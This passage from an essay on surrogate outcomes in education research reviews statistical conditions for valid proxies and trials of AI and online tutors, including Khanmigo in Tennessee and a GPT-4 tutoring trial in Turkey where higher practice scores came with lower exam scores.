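Tyler VanderWeele later identified three questions to ask about a prospective surrogate, which *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* recommends using alongside statistical measures. Could the treatment harm the outcome by a route that bypasses the surrogate, as the heart-rhythm drugs did? Could the surrogate and the outcome be correlated only because something else affects both? Could the treatment change the surrogate in different people from those in whom the surrogate affects the outcome?

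The last possibility is the least intuitive, because it can produce the paradox even if the treatment works entirely through the surrogate. In a group of 100 students, a new tutor might bring 20 to mastery without changing their test results. It might also distract five others, who would have reached mastery with the old tutor and passed the test as a result. Mastery never hurts anyone's result and sometimes helps, but five fewer students pass even though 15 more reach mastery.

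VanderWeele also gave conditions that are sufficient to rule the paradox out. With X for students' background characteristics, *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017) states them as follows, in slightly different notation:

- E(Y | Z, S, X) never falls when Z or S rises.
- P(S > s | Z, X) never falls when Z rises, for any cutoff s.

The first condition is that, among similar students, those with a higher surrogate do at least as well as those with a lower one, and students with the same surrogate do at least as well with the treatment as without it. The second is that the treatment makes high values of the surrogate at least as likely. The first condition is more lenient than Prentice's because it allows the treatment to help students in ways the surrogate misses, though not to harm them. The invented trial violates it, since the pass rate among students who reach mastery is 60% without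 the treatment and 45% with it.

But we know about that drop only because the students took the later test. A team with only the mastery data would have to argue from its knowledge of the tutor that such harm was unlikely. The conditions also concern averages, so a surrogate that meets them can still mislead about individual students.

Data can sometimes rule out the paradox even when none of these conditions holds. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) calculates the lowest average treatment effect compatible with the observed data. If that figure is above zero, there is no paradox. In the paper's terms, a criterion is optimal if a surrogate fails it only when the observed data are compatible with the paradox. None of the earlier criteria is optimal, so a surrogate can fail one of them even when the data rule out the paradox.

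### The surrogate index

All of these approaches can use a single measure, but a tutor affects students in several ways at once. Athey and colleagues combine short-term measures into a surrogate index, which is the outcome we would expect for a person with a given set of short-term results:

index(s, x) = E(Y | S = s, X = x)

Here S is a list of short-term measures. Researchers estimate the index in one dataset that includes both these measures and the long-term outcome. They don't need to know who in that dataset received the treatment. They then calculate the index for everyone in a new experiment, where the long-term outcome is still missing. The estimated long-term effect is the average index in the treatment group minus the average in the control group.

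In the simplest case, this means multiplying and adding. Suppose the school system's past data show that, among students with equal scores on an unaided quiz, those who reached mastery were 5 percentage points more likely to pass the later test. Among students with the same mastery status, each extra quiz point went with a pass rate 1.2 percentage points higher. The new tutor raises mastery by 30 percentage points but lowers the average quiz score by 4 points. The index predicts that the pass rate will change by 0.30 × 5 − 4 × 1.2 = −3.3 percentage points, close to the true −3. The forecast from mastery alone was +9.

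Athey and colleagues make the same point with online advertising. Clicks on informative ads predict purchases, but clickbait also gets clicks without making people more interested in the product. Measuring time spent on the seller's website as well as clicks would probably reduce the error.

Besides random assignment (or an adequate substitute for it), the method relies on two assumptions. Surrogacy is Prentice's condition applied to the full list of measures, meaning that once we know S and X, knowing the treatment doesn't help us predict Y. Comparability means the relationship between the measures and the outcome is the same in both datasets. If last year's students had to answer five questions in a row correctly to reach mastery and this year's need only three, comparability is likely to fail. We can't refute these assumptions using only the two datasets.

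Athey and colleagues tested these conditions in a case where the long-run outcomes were known. Greater Avenues for Independence (GAIN) was a job-training program for welfare recipients in California, which MDRC, a research organization, evaluated in randomized trials. In Riverside, the program raised employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points over nine years. Athey and colleagues estimated this effect without the long-run Riverside results, using an index built from records in three other places. An index based on the first six quarters of employment, earnings and welfare receipt gave an estimate of 6.1 points. Assuming that the average effect over those six quarters would last gave 11.7 points, which was too high because the program's effect faded. An index based on only one quarter gave 1.1 points.

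This result is impressive, but the case is an easy one because the early quarters are part of the nine-year average, and early and later employment are the same kind of outcome. A tutoring company would instead have to predict exam performance from practice behavior. With six quarters of data, the researchers found no sign of a surrogacy violation, but the index failed a check of comparability, which showed a small, statistically significant difference between Riverside and the other places. Without the surrogacy assumption, the same data were compatible with anything from an 18.6-point fall in employment to a 12.4-point rise.

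### How the index did in nine other trials

Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, ran a broader test with nine trials in development economics. The treatments included cash grants, deworming and psychotherapy, and the last results came 5 to 20 years later. For each trial, they hid the long-term outcomes, predicted them from earlier survey rounds and compared the predicted effect with the real one. They usually trained the prediction model on the trial's own control group, which should have made comparability a much smaller problem.

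Across ten versions of the method, the index underestimated effects by an average of 0.05 to 0.07 SD, when the average true effect was 0.105 SD. It therefore typically missed about half the benefit or more. The researchers suggest that the surveys didn't cover every way the treatment affected the outcome. They also note that predictions from statistical models tend to fall closer to the average than the true values do, which shrinks the difference between the groups.

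In return, the estimates were more precise. Their standard errors were on average 52% of those from the real long-term outcomes, because the index leaves out much of the random variation in people's lives.

Bernard and colleagues' suggestion to treat the index as a reasonable lower bound on the true effect seems too generous for any single decision. In the version they study most closely, the bias averaged −0.05 SD, with a standard deviation of about 0.09 across cases. If the biases are roughly normally distributed, the index overstated the effect more than a quarter of the time. If forecasts shrink toward zero, the index will understate harms as well as benefits.

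The strength of this shrinkage is harder to determine. When the researchers plotted the index's estimates against the trials' own, the average slope was 0.3, where an accurate method would give 1. However, noise in the trials' estimates also flattens the line. They tried to rule this out by plotting the index's error against the trial estimate, but that line's slope always equals the first slope minus one, so it adds no information. The average bias doesn't depend on either plot.

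The correlation between predicted and actual outcomes ranged from 0.02 to 0.92, but the bias was no smaller where the correlation was high. A measure can predict the outcome very well even if the treatment doesn't change that measure. Attendance may predict exam results very well, for example, but if a tutor has no effect on attendance, including it won't improve the forecast of the tutor's effect on those results.

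Controlling for people's background didn't help either, and made the bias slightly larger. The researchers think that leaving out the controls inflated the link between the surrogates and the outcome, which happened to offset part of the underestimate. They advise against relying on two errors to cancel out. The errors were smaller for simple treatments than for complex ones, but with only 16 treatments the difference could be due to chance.

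### Learned plug-in surrogates

The surrogate index uses background characteristics as well as short-term results. This is a problem in formal trials because regulators generally don't accept an endpoint that depends on what patients were like before treatment. In *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments*, Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues (2026) instead learn a score f(S) that uses only measures taken after treatment begins. Researchers fix the formula before the trial and analyze the score as if it were the target outcome.

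The obvious way to build such a score is to find whatever best predicts the outcome. As in the development trials, this can favor measures that the treatment doesn't affect, and it can mistake common causes for effects. Matching only the average effect is too easy, because under mild assumptions researchers can rescale any single measure that the treatment moves until its average effect equals the outcome's. Margueritte and colleagues therefore look for the score whose effects match the outcome's effects across different kinds of people:

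minimize the average over X of (effect on Y given X − effect on f(S) given X)²

They also show why researchers can't aim directly at the ideal, a score whose effect on each person tracks the effect on that person's outcome. Nobody receives both treatments, so researchers could not learn how the two effects are related across people even from infinitely many randomized trials. Accounts A and B were indistinguishable for the same reason.

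Even the researchers' own goal cannot always be met, because when background characteristics influence both the surrogates and the outcome, generally no score based on S alone gives unbiased estimates. The researchers recommend including baseline versions of the short-term measures among the background characteristics, and follow-up measurements of the common causes among the surrogates. For a tutoring trial, that would mean giving the same short quiz before and after the tutoring.

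They tested the method on the Infant Health and Development Program, a randomized trial of early support for premature babies with low birth weight. The target was IQ at age three, and the surrogates were measures of development up to age two. In the test data, the program raised IQ by 6.47 points. The best-performing version of the new method estimated 5.49 points and had an average error of 1.35, compared with 1.70 to 2.32 for two versions of the surrogate index. The uncertainty ranges overlap heavily, and all the methods would have led to the same decision. The training and test data came from the same trial, so the test doesn't show how well a score would work for a different program.

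The work gives researchers a better target for learning a score, and they can use this target without seeing the trial's results. The method still relies on Prentice's condition and on comparability. Because researchers fix the score in advance, the treatment must also affect the short-term measures in the trial as it did in the earlier data.

### What each approach needs

| Approach | Data | What researchers still have to assume |
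|---|---|---|
| Prentice's condition | A large trial with both the surrogate and the target outcome | The next treatment will have the same relationship between the two |
| Proportion explained | A trial with an effect about four or more standard errors from zero | No important common causes of surrogate and outcome are missing |
| Principal surrogacy | A trial with both measures, plus information about how people would respond to the other treatment | The method for filling in unseen responses is right |
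| Trial-level association | Both measures in many trials | The new treatment resembles the earlier ones |
| VanderWeele's conditions | Both measures for the treatment in question, or good knowledge of how it works | No important background characteristic is missing |
| Surrogate index | Short-term results from a trial, and long-term results from other people | Surrogacy and comparability |
| Learned plug-in surrogate | Earlier data on the treatment's short-term effects, and separate long-term data | Surrogacy, comparability and similar short-term effects in the new trial |

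A single trial can show that a surrogate failed, but it can't establish that the surrogate will work for a new kind of treatment, however many students take part. The trial gives one effect on the surrogate and one on the outcome. Plotted against each other, they make a single point, and any number of lines relating the two effects could pass through it. A larger trial locates the point more precisely but doesn't show which line is right. Even if Prentice's condition held exactly for the treatment and comparison in that trial, it might not hold for a new treatment, which could add a harm that the old one didn't have.

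Experience with one treatment can still inform decisions about similar ones. Prentice thought a surrogate established for one mammography program might serve for a range of others, and Athey and colleagues want researchers to build a public library of indices that have matched long-term results. A school system considering a tutor that chooses the problems and decides when a student has mastered a skill would need later test scores from students who used tutors of that kind.

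## Time and activity on the platform: the reading-tutor and Khanmigo trials

*Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) reports two trials, each in a different school district, that tested whether a human helper would get students to spend more time on an AI reading tutor. The trials also measured how well the students read afterward.

### Adding a human helper to a reading tutor

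All students in the two trials had at least two 30-minute sessions a week set aside for the platform. The researchers randomly assigned some to work alone and others to work in groups of two to five with a human helper, who encouraged them and fixed technical problems but did not teach reading. In District A, 174 students in grades 1 to 5 took part, and the helpers were staff at five after-school sites. In District B, 181 students in grades 1 to 3 took part, but only 36 had a helper. The helpers there were middle school students who did well in English.

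Sessions with a helper began with a ten-minute check-in and ended with a short reflection, which left about 15 minutes for reading on the platform, compared with the full 30 for students working alone. Students with helpers still used the platform more, because those working alone hardly used it; 39% of them in District A and 47% in District B never opened it.

| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
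| Minutes per week, students working alone | 2.2 | 5.2 |
| Extra minutes per week with a helper | 1.0 | 4.4 |
| Extra minutes over the whole trial | about 22 | about 98 |
| Stories per week, students working alone | 0.28 | 1.14 |
| Extra stories per week with a helper | 0.20 (71%) | 0.92 (80%) |
| Effect on reading score | −0.052 SD | −0.129 SD |
| Standard error | 0.086 | 0.143 |
| 95% confidence interval | −0.22 to 0.12 SD | −0.41 to 0.15 SD |

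The intervals in the last row extend 1.96 standard errors on either side of each estimate. They may be slightly too narrow, because students in the same group shared a helper and the reported standard errors don't appear to account for this.

In District A, the helpers raised engagement by 71%, but from a very low starting level. The increase came to about four extra stories per student over the whole trial, and even the extra minute a week could be due to chance. A company could still truthfully report that the helpers raised engagement by 71% and 80%.

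### Three explanations for a null result

There are three possible reasons why reading scores did not detectably rise. The helpers may have increased use too little to matter, the trials may have been too imprecise to detect a gain, or more time on the platform may not improve reading. Only the last would be evidence against using platform time as a proxy.

To judge whether use rose enough, we need to know roughly how much an hour of practice raises scores. We have no good estimate for this platform, but *Computer-assisted learning in the real world* (Eames, Brunskill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 6.6 hours of math practice on Khan Academy over a year raises a classroom's math scores by 0.031 SD, or about 0.0047 SD per hour. At that rate, the extra use would raise scores by 0.002 SD in District A and 0.008 SD in District B. If reading practice were ten times as effective per hour,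 the gain in District B would be 0.08 SD, still well inside the confidence interval.

This calculation assumes that every minute on the platform adds to learning. The reading platform's provider says that students typically begin to benefit at 30 minutes a week. If that is right, most of the extra minutes may have had no benefit. Only one school came close to 30 minutes, averaging 18 without helpers and 27 with them, and 25 of its students were in the trial. Emma Brunskill expected to find a similar minimum for Khan Academy, but she says in Stanford's *Even small amounts of online math practice can improve skills* (2026) that the gains were roughly linear. In either case, there was no reason to expect a visible improvement in reading.

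The trials were also too imprecise to detect an effect as small as 0.008 SD. To have an 80% chance of being detected, an effect must be about 2.8 times the standard error, or 0.24 SD in District A and 0.40 SD in District B. By the earlier rule of thumb, detecting 0.008 SD would take 250,000 students in each group.

Fixing only one of these problems would not have been enough to detect an effect. If the helpers had added 25 minutes a week for 22 weeks, most students would have reached about the recommended amount. At the Khan Academy rate, reading scores would then have risen by about 0.04 SD, too little for either trial to distinguish from zero. If the researchers had instead enrolled a hundred times as many students, the standard error in District B would have fallen to about 0.014 SD, still larger than the 0.008 SD effect they were looking for.

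The data are therefore consistent with the first two explanations, and either is enough to explain the result. They provide almost no evidence about the third, because these trials would probably have looked much the same whether platform time was an excellent proxy for reading gains or a useless one. Robinson told a reporter something similar about AI tutoring itself: "We never really got close enough to the dosage needed to find out."

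A null result would count against the proxy only if the trial had greatly increased use and the interval around the effect was narrow. For example, Eames and colleagues project a gain of 0.085 SD from 30 minutes of Khan Academy a week. If a trial added 30 minutes a week and found an interval of −0.03 to 0.03 SD, that would be strong evidence that the extra minutes had not had the expected effect.

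The trials are more informative for a district deciding whether to hire helpers. The intervals exclude gains above 0.12 SD in District A and 0.15 SD in District B, while tutoring programs in randomized trials average gains of about 0.3 SD, according to the research that Oreopoulos and Low review. So a helper who keeps students on task for a few more minutes does not replace a tutor who teaches. The intervals also don't rule out harm. The precision-weighted average of the two estimates is −0.07 SD, with an interval from −0.22 to 0.07.

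### Two years of Khanmigo in Tennessee

A trial in Hamilton County, Tennessee, produced a much larger increase in use. Oreopoulos and Low studied 18 middle schools where students who were behind in math already attended daily remedial sessions of 25 to 40 minutes. Within each school, they randomly assigned one or two of the three grades to spend those sessions on Khan Academy, with Khanmigo available. The other grades continued their usual remedial work, which in 14 of the 18 schools included other math software.

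Assignment to the program added about 31 minutes of Khan Academy practice a week. It raised scores on MAP, a standardized math test that the district gives three times a year, by 0.06 SD per school year (95% confidence interval −0.01 to 0.13). The effect was 0.02 SD in the first year and 0.08 SD in the second, when the interval just excluded zero. A more precise analysis, which used every testing term, found a gain of 1.3 national percentile ranks per term (p = 0.04 with the main method and 0.051 with a more conservative one). This is decent evidence of a small benefit, but chance could still explain the result.

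The estimated effect was larger in the second year, when students practiced for an average of 10.8 hours, than in the first, when they averaged 5.7. However, the difference between the two years' effects could easily be chance (p = 0.61), so it doesn't show that more practice increased the effect. Estimates also varied when average practice time was the same. Students averaged 4.8 hours in both the winter and spring terms of the second year, but the estimated effects were 0.02 SD in winter and 0.07 SD in spring.

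The trial's largest figure, 0.14 SD, is an estimate for students who take part for a full year. Students left the remedial program when their scores improved enough, but they stayed in the analysis. In the second year, students in the grades assigned to Khan Academy spent about 60% of their terms in remedial sessions, and dividing the estimated effect of 0.084 SD by that share gives about 0.14. This calculation assumes that the program affects students only while they are attending. If they keep some of the benefit after they leave, 0.14 is too high. The division also widens the confidence interval to roughly 0.01 to 0.27, so the evidence for 0.14 is no stronger than the evidence for 0.084.

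Sal Khan, Khan Academy's founder, prefers the larger number. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, he argues that 0.06 and 0.08 SD understate the result because they include students who were no longer in the program. He also stresses that the comparison students often had other software, so the trial measured what Khan Academy adds to existing tools. This second point is a good one, and it matters when comparing the trial with studies that had weaker comparison groups.

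But Khan describes the 0.14 SD as the gain among students whom the researchers "isolated" because they stayed in the program for the whole second year. The researchers avoided that comparison because students leave the program by scoring well. If the program works, its most successful students leave and the ones it helped least remain. Consistent with this, among students still in remedial sessions, those in the Khan Academy grades had started the term 0.09 SD behind the comparison students, compared with 0.04 SD in the full sample. Comparing only the students who stayed would therefore probably have understated Khan Academy's effect.

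A district that buys the program for its remedial classes should expect 0.06 to 0.08 SD, because some of its students will leave too. The 0.14 SD estimate is more relevant to a student who will need the sessions all year.

### Did the AI tutor contribute?

The trial tested Khan Academy and Khanmigo together, so the gain could have come from the practice, the AI tutor or both. The main reason to credit practice is that students rarely messaged the tutor. Oreopoulos and Low matched messages to exercise records for 563 students in the second year, defining a session as the time from the start of one exercise to the start of the next. The median student messaged Khanmigo in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake.

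| Type of message | Share |
|---|---|
| Short answers to Khanmigo's own questions, without explanation | 39.4% |
| Clicks on suggested prompts | 24.2% |
| A mathematical question or a step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| "idk", requests for the answer and similar | 12.6% |
| Off-task | 9.3% |

These shares cover about 94,000 messages, or 168 per student, so students sent an average of 24 messages in a year that contained a question or some reasoning. The typical student sent fewer, because a minority of students wrote most of the messages. Short answers don't necessarily show disengagement, since Khanmigo is designed to ask questions that invite them, but the tutor had little conversation to respond to.

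The gain per hour of practice also looks ordinary. The researchers estimate it at 0.0072 SD, close to the 0.0047 SD that Eames and colleagues found for Khan Academy without an AI tutor. This similarity is weak evidence, because the confidence interval runs from about zero to 0.015 SD, so the tutor might have doubled the gain from an hour of practice or added nothing. The studies also made different comparisons. In Tennessee, an hour on Khan Academy replaced an hour of other remedial math, while Eames and colleagues compared classrooms that used the platform more with classrooms that used it less.

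Within the grades that had the program, students who brought one more skill a week to proficiency scored 0.015 SD higher at the end of the term. Students who chatted more with Khanmigo also scored slightly higher, but this association disappeared once the researchers adjusted for skills. They treat both results as descriptive, since nobody randomized how much students chatted. The adjustment also hides any benefit that comes from Khanmigo helping students master more skills, because it compares students who mastered the same number.

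So practice is the more likely explanation, but the design can't establish it. The program also placed students in exercises based on their MAP scores and made the sessions more uniform, and either could have helped. A third group with Khan Academy but no Khanmigo would have isolated the tutor's contribution. Because placement was based on MAP scores, it's also unclear whether students learned more math or mainly practiced what MAP tests. The researchers plan to check this with Tennessee's state exam, which has no connection to the platform's placement system.

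The right proxy depends on the claim it is meant to support. Practice minutes rose a lot, which is consistent with a gain from the program as a whole. But neither that rise nor the fact that nearly every student tried the AI tutor shows whether the tutor helped. A team that wanted to improve the tutor would have to look at students' conversations with it.

In January 2026, Khan Academy set Khanmigo to open automatically shortly after the page loaded, but the researchers found no detectable change in how often students wrote to it. Khan agrees that students rarely used the tutor. He told Chalkbeat that the trial highlighted "how much motivation matters", and Khan Academy has since built Khanmigo more deeply into practice.

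### Why heavy users' gains mislead

When average use is this low, many companies' studies look at the students who did use the software. Laurence Holt criticized these studies in *The 5 Percent Problem* (Education Next, 2024). He collected studies of four math products that reported gains of 0.14 to 0.26 SD for students who used the product as recommended. In the Khan Academy study, 4.7% of students did so.

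Like the keen students in the earlier example, heavy users may have done well for other reasons. Their teachers may also be well organized, so they schedule regular practice and teach well. Holt suggests that these students might have gained as much from pencil and paper.

The Khan Academy study itself contains evidence of this problem. In *Estimating the causal effects of Khan Academy MAP Accelerator across demographic subgroups*, Grimaldi, Weatherholtz and Hill analyzed data on 181,000 students from 99 districts. Students who spent more time on the math platform improved more in math, but also in reading. Math practice is unlikely to have caused the reading gains, so heavy users probably had some other advantage, such as more support at home.

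To remove this advantage, the researchers subtracted the difference in reading from the difference in math, which left 0.26 SD. This works only if whatever sets heavy users apart helps equally in both subjects. Parents who make sure homework gets done might help equally in both, but a good math teacher would not, and a student's teacher, school and district together accounted for 57% of the variation in use. Khan Academy's own research list, Grimaldi's *Multiple Studies Show Khan Academy Drives Learning Gains*, classes a 2022 report on heavy users as correlational.

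Eames and colleagues used a better method on three years of data from over 200,000 students. They used the average practice time of a student's classmates instead of the student's own, so one student's burst of motivation can't explain the result. They also compared students and teachers with themselves in other years, which removes stable differences in ability or teaching quality.

The results could still be biased. Coauthor Bogdan Yamkovenko of Khan Academy explains in *Isolating the Impact of EdTech in Real-World Classrooms* that a teacher might start using the platform more in the same year that something else improves. The researchers argue that this is unlikely to explain their results, because changes in math practice were unrelated to reading scores and teachers at the same school tended to change their use together, which suggests that school policy caused the change.

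Their projected gain from 30 minutes a week is 0.085 SD, about a third of the 0.26 SD in the earlier study. Part of the difference comes from the units. The earlier study measured gains against the spread among students who had started with the same score, which is narrower than the spread among all students. If fall and spring scores have a correlation of 0.85, for instance, 0.26 on that scale is about 0.14 on the usual one. Some of the heavy users presumably also practiced for much longer than 30 minutes a week. Selection probably explains part of what is left, but these figures aren't enough to work out how much.

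Results from heavy users can be misleading even within a randomized trial that finds a benefit. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues, 2026) tested Medly, an AI tutor, with English students preparing for GCSE science exams. For four weeks, students either did a weekly activity on Medly or revised the same topic with other materials of their choice. Students assigned to Medly scored 0.33 SD higher on a short test at the end (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.48).

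Among the students with Medly, each additional question answered was associated with 0.18 more marks on the test, after adjusting for earlier scores. The estimated effect also grew when the analysis included only Medly users who had answered at least 10, 20 or 30 questions. A product team might conclude that it should get everyone to answer more questions. By this reasoning, about 14 extra questions would double the 2.56-mark benefit of being assigned to Medly.

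Harrison and colleagues do not draw that conclusion, because students chose how many questions to answer, and those who answered more may have been more motivated or had easier access to a device. They base their causal claim only on the comparison between the assigned groups. They suggest testing whether answering more questions helps by randomly varying how much practice students get or how strongly teachers encourage it.

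Even the comparison of assigned groups needs some caution. Medly funded the evaluation, the test was not standardized, and 31% of the students who took the first test did not take the last one, with more missing from the comparison group. These problems affect the estimate of how well Medly works, but the problem with the engagement figures would remain even in a perfectly run trial.

### The same extra minutes can be worth very different amounts

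*How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains* (Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal, 2026) found a far larger effect from a similar increase in use. The researchers studied schools in India that already had Khan Academy and randomly assigned some of them a computer lab supervisor who made sure students practiced. Use rose from 7 to 47 minutes a week. According to Grimaldi, math scores rose by 0.44 to 0.47 SD.

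Over the 31 weeks of the trial, 40 extra minutes a week comes to about 21 hours, which makes the effect 0.02 SD per hour. That is about three times the estimate from Tennessee and more than four times the one from Eames and colleagues. The lab supervisors may have done more than add minutes, for example by stopping students from guessing. Practice may also have replaced less useful activities in India than in Tennessee, where the comparison students were getting remedial teaching. Either way, a forecast based on minutes alone would have been badly wrong in at least one of the two places.

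The benefit of an hour of practice also varies between American classrooms. Oreopoulos and Low report that Eames and colleagues' estimate rises from 0.0047 to 0.0086 SD per hour in classrooms where students turn practice time into mastered skills most efficiently. Brunskill recommends that teachers focus on students' progress through skills rather than on hours of practice. This seems sensible for a teacher who wants to know whether practice is productive, though easier questions would also raise the number of mastered skills.

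*Streaks to success* (Aulagnon, 2025) reports a trial in Peru that compared ways of increasing students' use of a math platform. The 60,000 students were sent messages highlighting their practice streaks, personalized reminders, generic reminders or no messages. Streak messages increased use more than generic reminders did. Among the 1,500 students who took a test at the end, those who got streak messages did better in math than those who got no messages, but not significantly better than those who got the other messages.

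This could mean that the extra practice from streaks helped less, perhaps because students logged on briefly to keep a streak going. But if the 1,500 students were split evenly among the four groups, each had about 375, only enough to reliably detect a difference of about 0.2 SD or more. That would be a remarkably large advantage for a streak message over a reminder.

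## Success while the AI is available: the Turkish high-school trial

A team that doesn't trust minutes as a measure can count correct answers instead. But when students can ask an AI for help as they work, their scores depend partly on the AI. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, reports a trial at a Turkish high school in the fall of 2023 that measured students' success both with the AI and without it. *PNAS* published the study in 2025 as *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*.

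Nearly 1,000 students in grades 9 to 11 took part in four 90-minute math sessions, which covered about 15% of the semester's curriculum. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, and students worked on practice problems and then took an exam without books or laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled a practice problem, and practice and exam scores both counted toward students' grades.

The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three kinds of practice. The control classes had only their textbooks and notes. A second group also had a plain chat with OpenAI's GPT-4, instructed to help with the problem and follow the student's instructions. The third group had a tutor built on the same model, with two safeguards in its instructions: the correct solution with teachers' notes on common mistakes, and a rule to give hints but never the full solution.

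The main analysis covers 839 students. It leaves out honors classes, because the school did not assign students to them at random. Scores are out of 100.

| | Average without AI | Effect of the plain chat (95% interval) | Effect of the safeguarded tutor (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice, with the AI available | 28.4 | +13.7 (7.6 to 19.8) | +36.1 (29.8 to 42.4) |
| Exam, without it | 32.1 | −5.4 (−9.7 to −1.1) | −0.4 (−2.9 to 2.1) |

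Practice scores were 48% higher than the control average with the plain chat and 127% higher with the tutor. Exam scores were 17% lower than the control average with the plain chat, a difference of about 0.19 SD.

The 17% estimate of the harm is uncertain. A simpler comparison that the researchers had registered in advance gave a loss of 3.5 points (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 5.7), or about 11%. That interval is probably too narrow, because the test does not appear to account for whole classes being assigned together. Other versions of the main analysis gave losses of 4.1 to 6.9 points.

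Students didn't notice the harm. After each exam, they rated how much they had learned and how well they had done. The figures below are differences from the control group's ratings, in units of roughly one standard deviation.

| | Plain chat (95% interval) | Safeguarded tutor (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| How much they learned | −0.08 (−0.24 to 0.08) | +0.07 (−0.04 to 0.18) |
| How well they did on the exam | −0.02 (−0.17 to 0.13) | +0.13 (0.02 to 0.24) |
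| How useful the practice was | +0.11 (−0.05 to 0.27) | +0.27 (0.16 to 0.38) |

Students with the plain chat were also willing to give up 2.2 more minutes of exam time for AI help than the control group (0.9 to 3.6), and students with the tutor were willing to give up 3.7 more (2.6 to 4.8). A company that relied on student surveys would have had no reason to withdraw the plain chat.

### How the scores came apart

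Suppose two students can each solve three of ten practice problems alone. One asks the AI chat for all ten answers, and it gets five right, so she scores five instead of three. The other works without AI and scores three, but while struggling with the rest he learns to solve one more kind of problem. On the exam, where neither has AI, he solves four and she solves three. Her practice score was higher because she had the chat's help, but she missed the practice that helped him on the exam.

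In this example, she has learned less than her classmate but hasn't become worse at math. The same may be true of the Turkish students, since the trial compared them with the control group and didn't test them before each session.

Practice scores made the plain chat look clearly better than no AI, but students who used it did worse on the exam. Within any one group, the two scores would tend to rise together, because students with good earlier grades did better on both. A treatment that raises one score and lowers the other, even though the two are positively correlated, fits the pattern of the surrogate paradox.

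Practice scores ranked the two AI tools correctly. Students with the safeguarded tutor scored 22 points higher than those with the plain chat in practice, and 5 points higher on the exam. A company using practice scores to choose between the tools would have chosen the better one, and might then have trusted those scores more. The scores were misleading only in the comparison with no AI, which a company that has already launched a tutor may never make.

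The tutor's null result is fairly informative, because even the top of its exam interval, 2.1 points, is only about 6% of the estimated practice gain. The tutor's instructions suggest how practice scores could more than double without students learning more. The model could give the next step if a student was stuck, and it had to indicate whether a proposed answer was correct. By the fourth session, attempted answers were the most common type of first message (24%). Some of these attempts were surely honest work, but a student could also keep guessing until the tutor confirmed an answer, which wasn't possible during the exam.

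*Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) says the reason for the missing gain is unclear but suggests that students may have disengaged once they realized the tutor would not give them answers. Alp Sungu, one of the Turkish trial's researchers, is a coauthor. The trial's logs don't support this explanation. Students with the tutor sent more messages than those with the plain chat, and the gap grew over the sessions. They also spent 2.0 minutes longer in conversation (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 2.7); the plain-chat average was 15.5 minutes. Still, some students may have given up while others wrote more.

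### Did students copy the answers?

Bastani and colleagues think the plain chat more likely did harm because students used it as a "crutch" and skipped the thinking than because it taught them wrong methods.

The researchers asked the chatbot "What is the answer?" ten times for each of the 57 practice problems. It was right 51% of the time, used a wrong method 42% of the time and made an arithmetic error 8% of the time. During practice, the chatbot's effect on students' scores was 45 points lower on a problem where it always used a wrong method than on one where it never did. On the matching exam problem, the difference was only 2.9 points and not statistically significant. This suggests that students hadn't absorbed the wrong methods, since they would then have been expected to repeat them on the exam.

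That argument is reasonable, but the interval around the 2.9 points runs from a 10.7-point loss to a 4.9-point gain, so wrong methods could still have caused some of the harm. The same analysis estimates that a chat that never made mistakes would have lowered exam scores by 3.5 points, about two-thirds of the total harm, with an interval from an 8.8-point loss to a 1.8-point gain. The best guess is therefore that most of the harm had nothing to do with errors, but the data don't establish this.

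The researchers also point out that the AI's arithmetic errors lowered practice scores about as much as its wrong methods did. High-school students know arithmetic, so those who were reading the solutions should have caught more of the arithmetic errors. This is weaker evidence, because a student could also follow the method closely and trust the computer with the sums.

The messages are more direct evidence. In each session, between 49% and 68% of first messages to the plain chat asked for the answer or repeated the question. The chat already had the problem and would typically reply to a repeated question with a solution, though pasting in a question is a natural way to begin.

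Distraction from laptops and fatigue from the novelty of AI are less plausible explanations for the harm, because students with the safeguarded tutor had the same laptops and model and did no worse than the control group. The trial can't show which safeguard prevented the harm, because the tutor both had the correct solution and withheld it. A fourth group, using a chat that had the solutions and gave them out freely, would have separated the two effects.

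Copying seems the likeliest main cause. The school had also given students a reason to copy, since practice scores counted toward their grades.

### How far the result extends

The trial took place in one school, where 77% of the students had two parents with college degrees and 62% had private tutors. The exam came right after practice, so we don't know whether the difference would have lasted a week. Four sessions are also too few to show what happens when students use such a tool all year. They might learn to use it better, or they might fall further behind as new topics build on ones they skipped.

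The model is also old, and today's models would get far more than 51% of these problems right. Greater accuracy would remove whatever harm came from errors, but it would make practice scores more misleading. The trial's estimates imply that, on problems where the plain chat made no errors, it raised practice scores by 36 points and the safeguarded tutor raised them by 34. With an accurate model, practice scores might therefore no longer distinguish the tool that harmed learning from the one that didn't. This is an extrapolation, because the problems GPT-4 got right were probably easier in other ways.

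Plain AI access doesn't always reduce learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay, with or without an off-the-shelf AI. Those with AI scored higher on an unaided test immediately afterward, and a smaller gain remained a week later. The gain lasted among students who used the AI as a tutor and faded among those who had it write for them. This comparison is less reliable than the overall result, because students who ask for explanations may differ from those who don't. But the comparison fits the Turkish evidence, and an AI would plausibly help more with reading about something new than with practicing a procedure.

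There are also signs of the Turkish pattern outside that school. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) analyzes logs from ALEKS, a commercial learning platform, and finds that students spent less time on math problems and learned less from them. It attributes both declines to generative AI, but without random assignment, other changes over the same years are harder to rule out as causes.

One remedy is to leave assisted answers out of the metric, as Khan Academy does with next-item correctness. Another is to change what students do around the chat so that they learn more from practice.

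### Choosing the next problem: the Taipei trial

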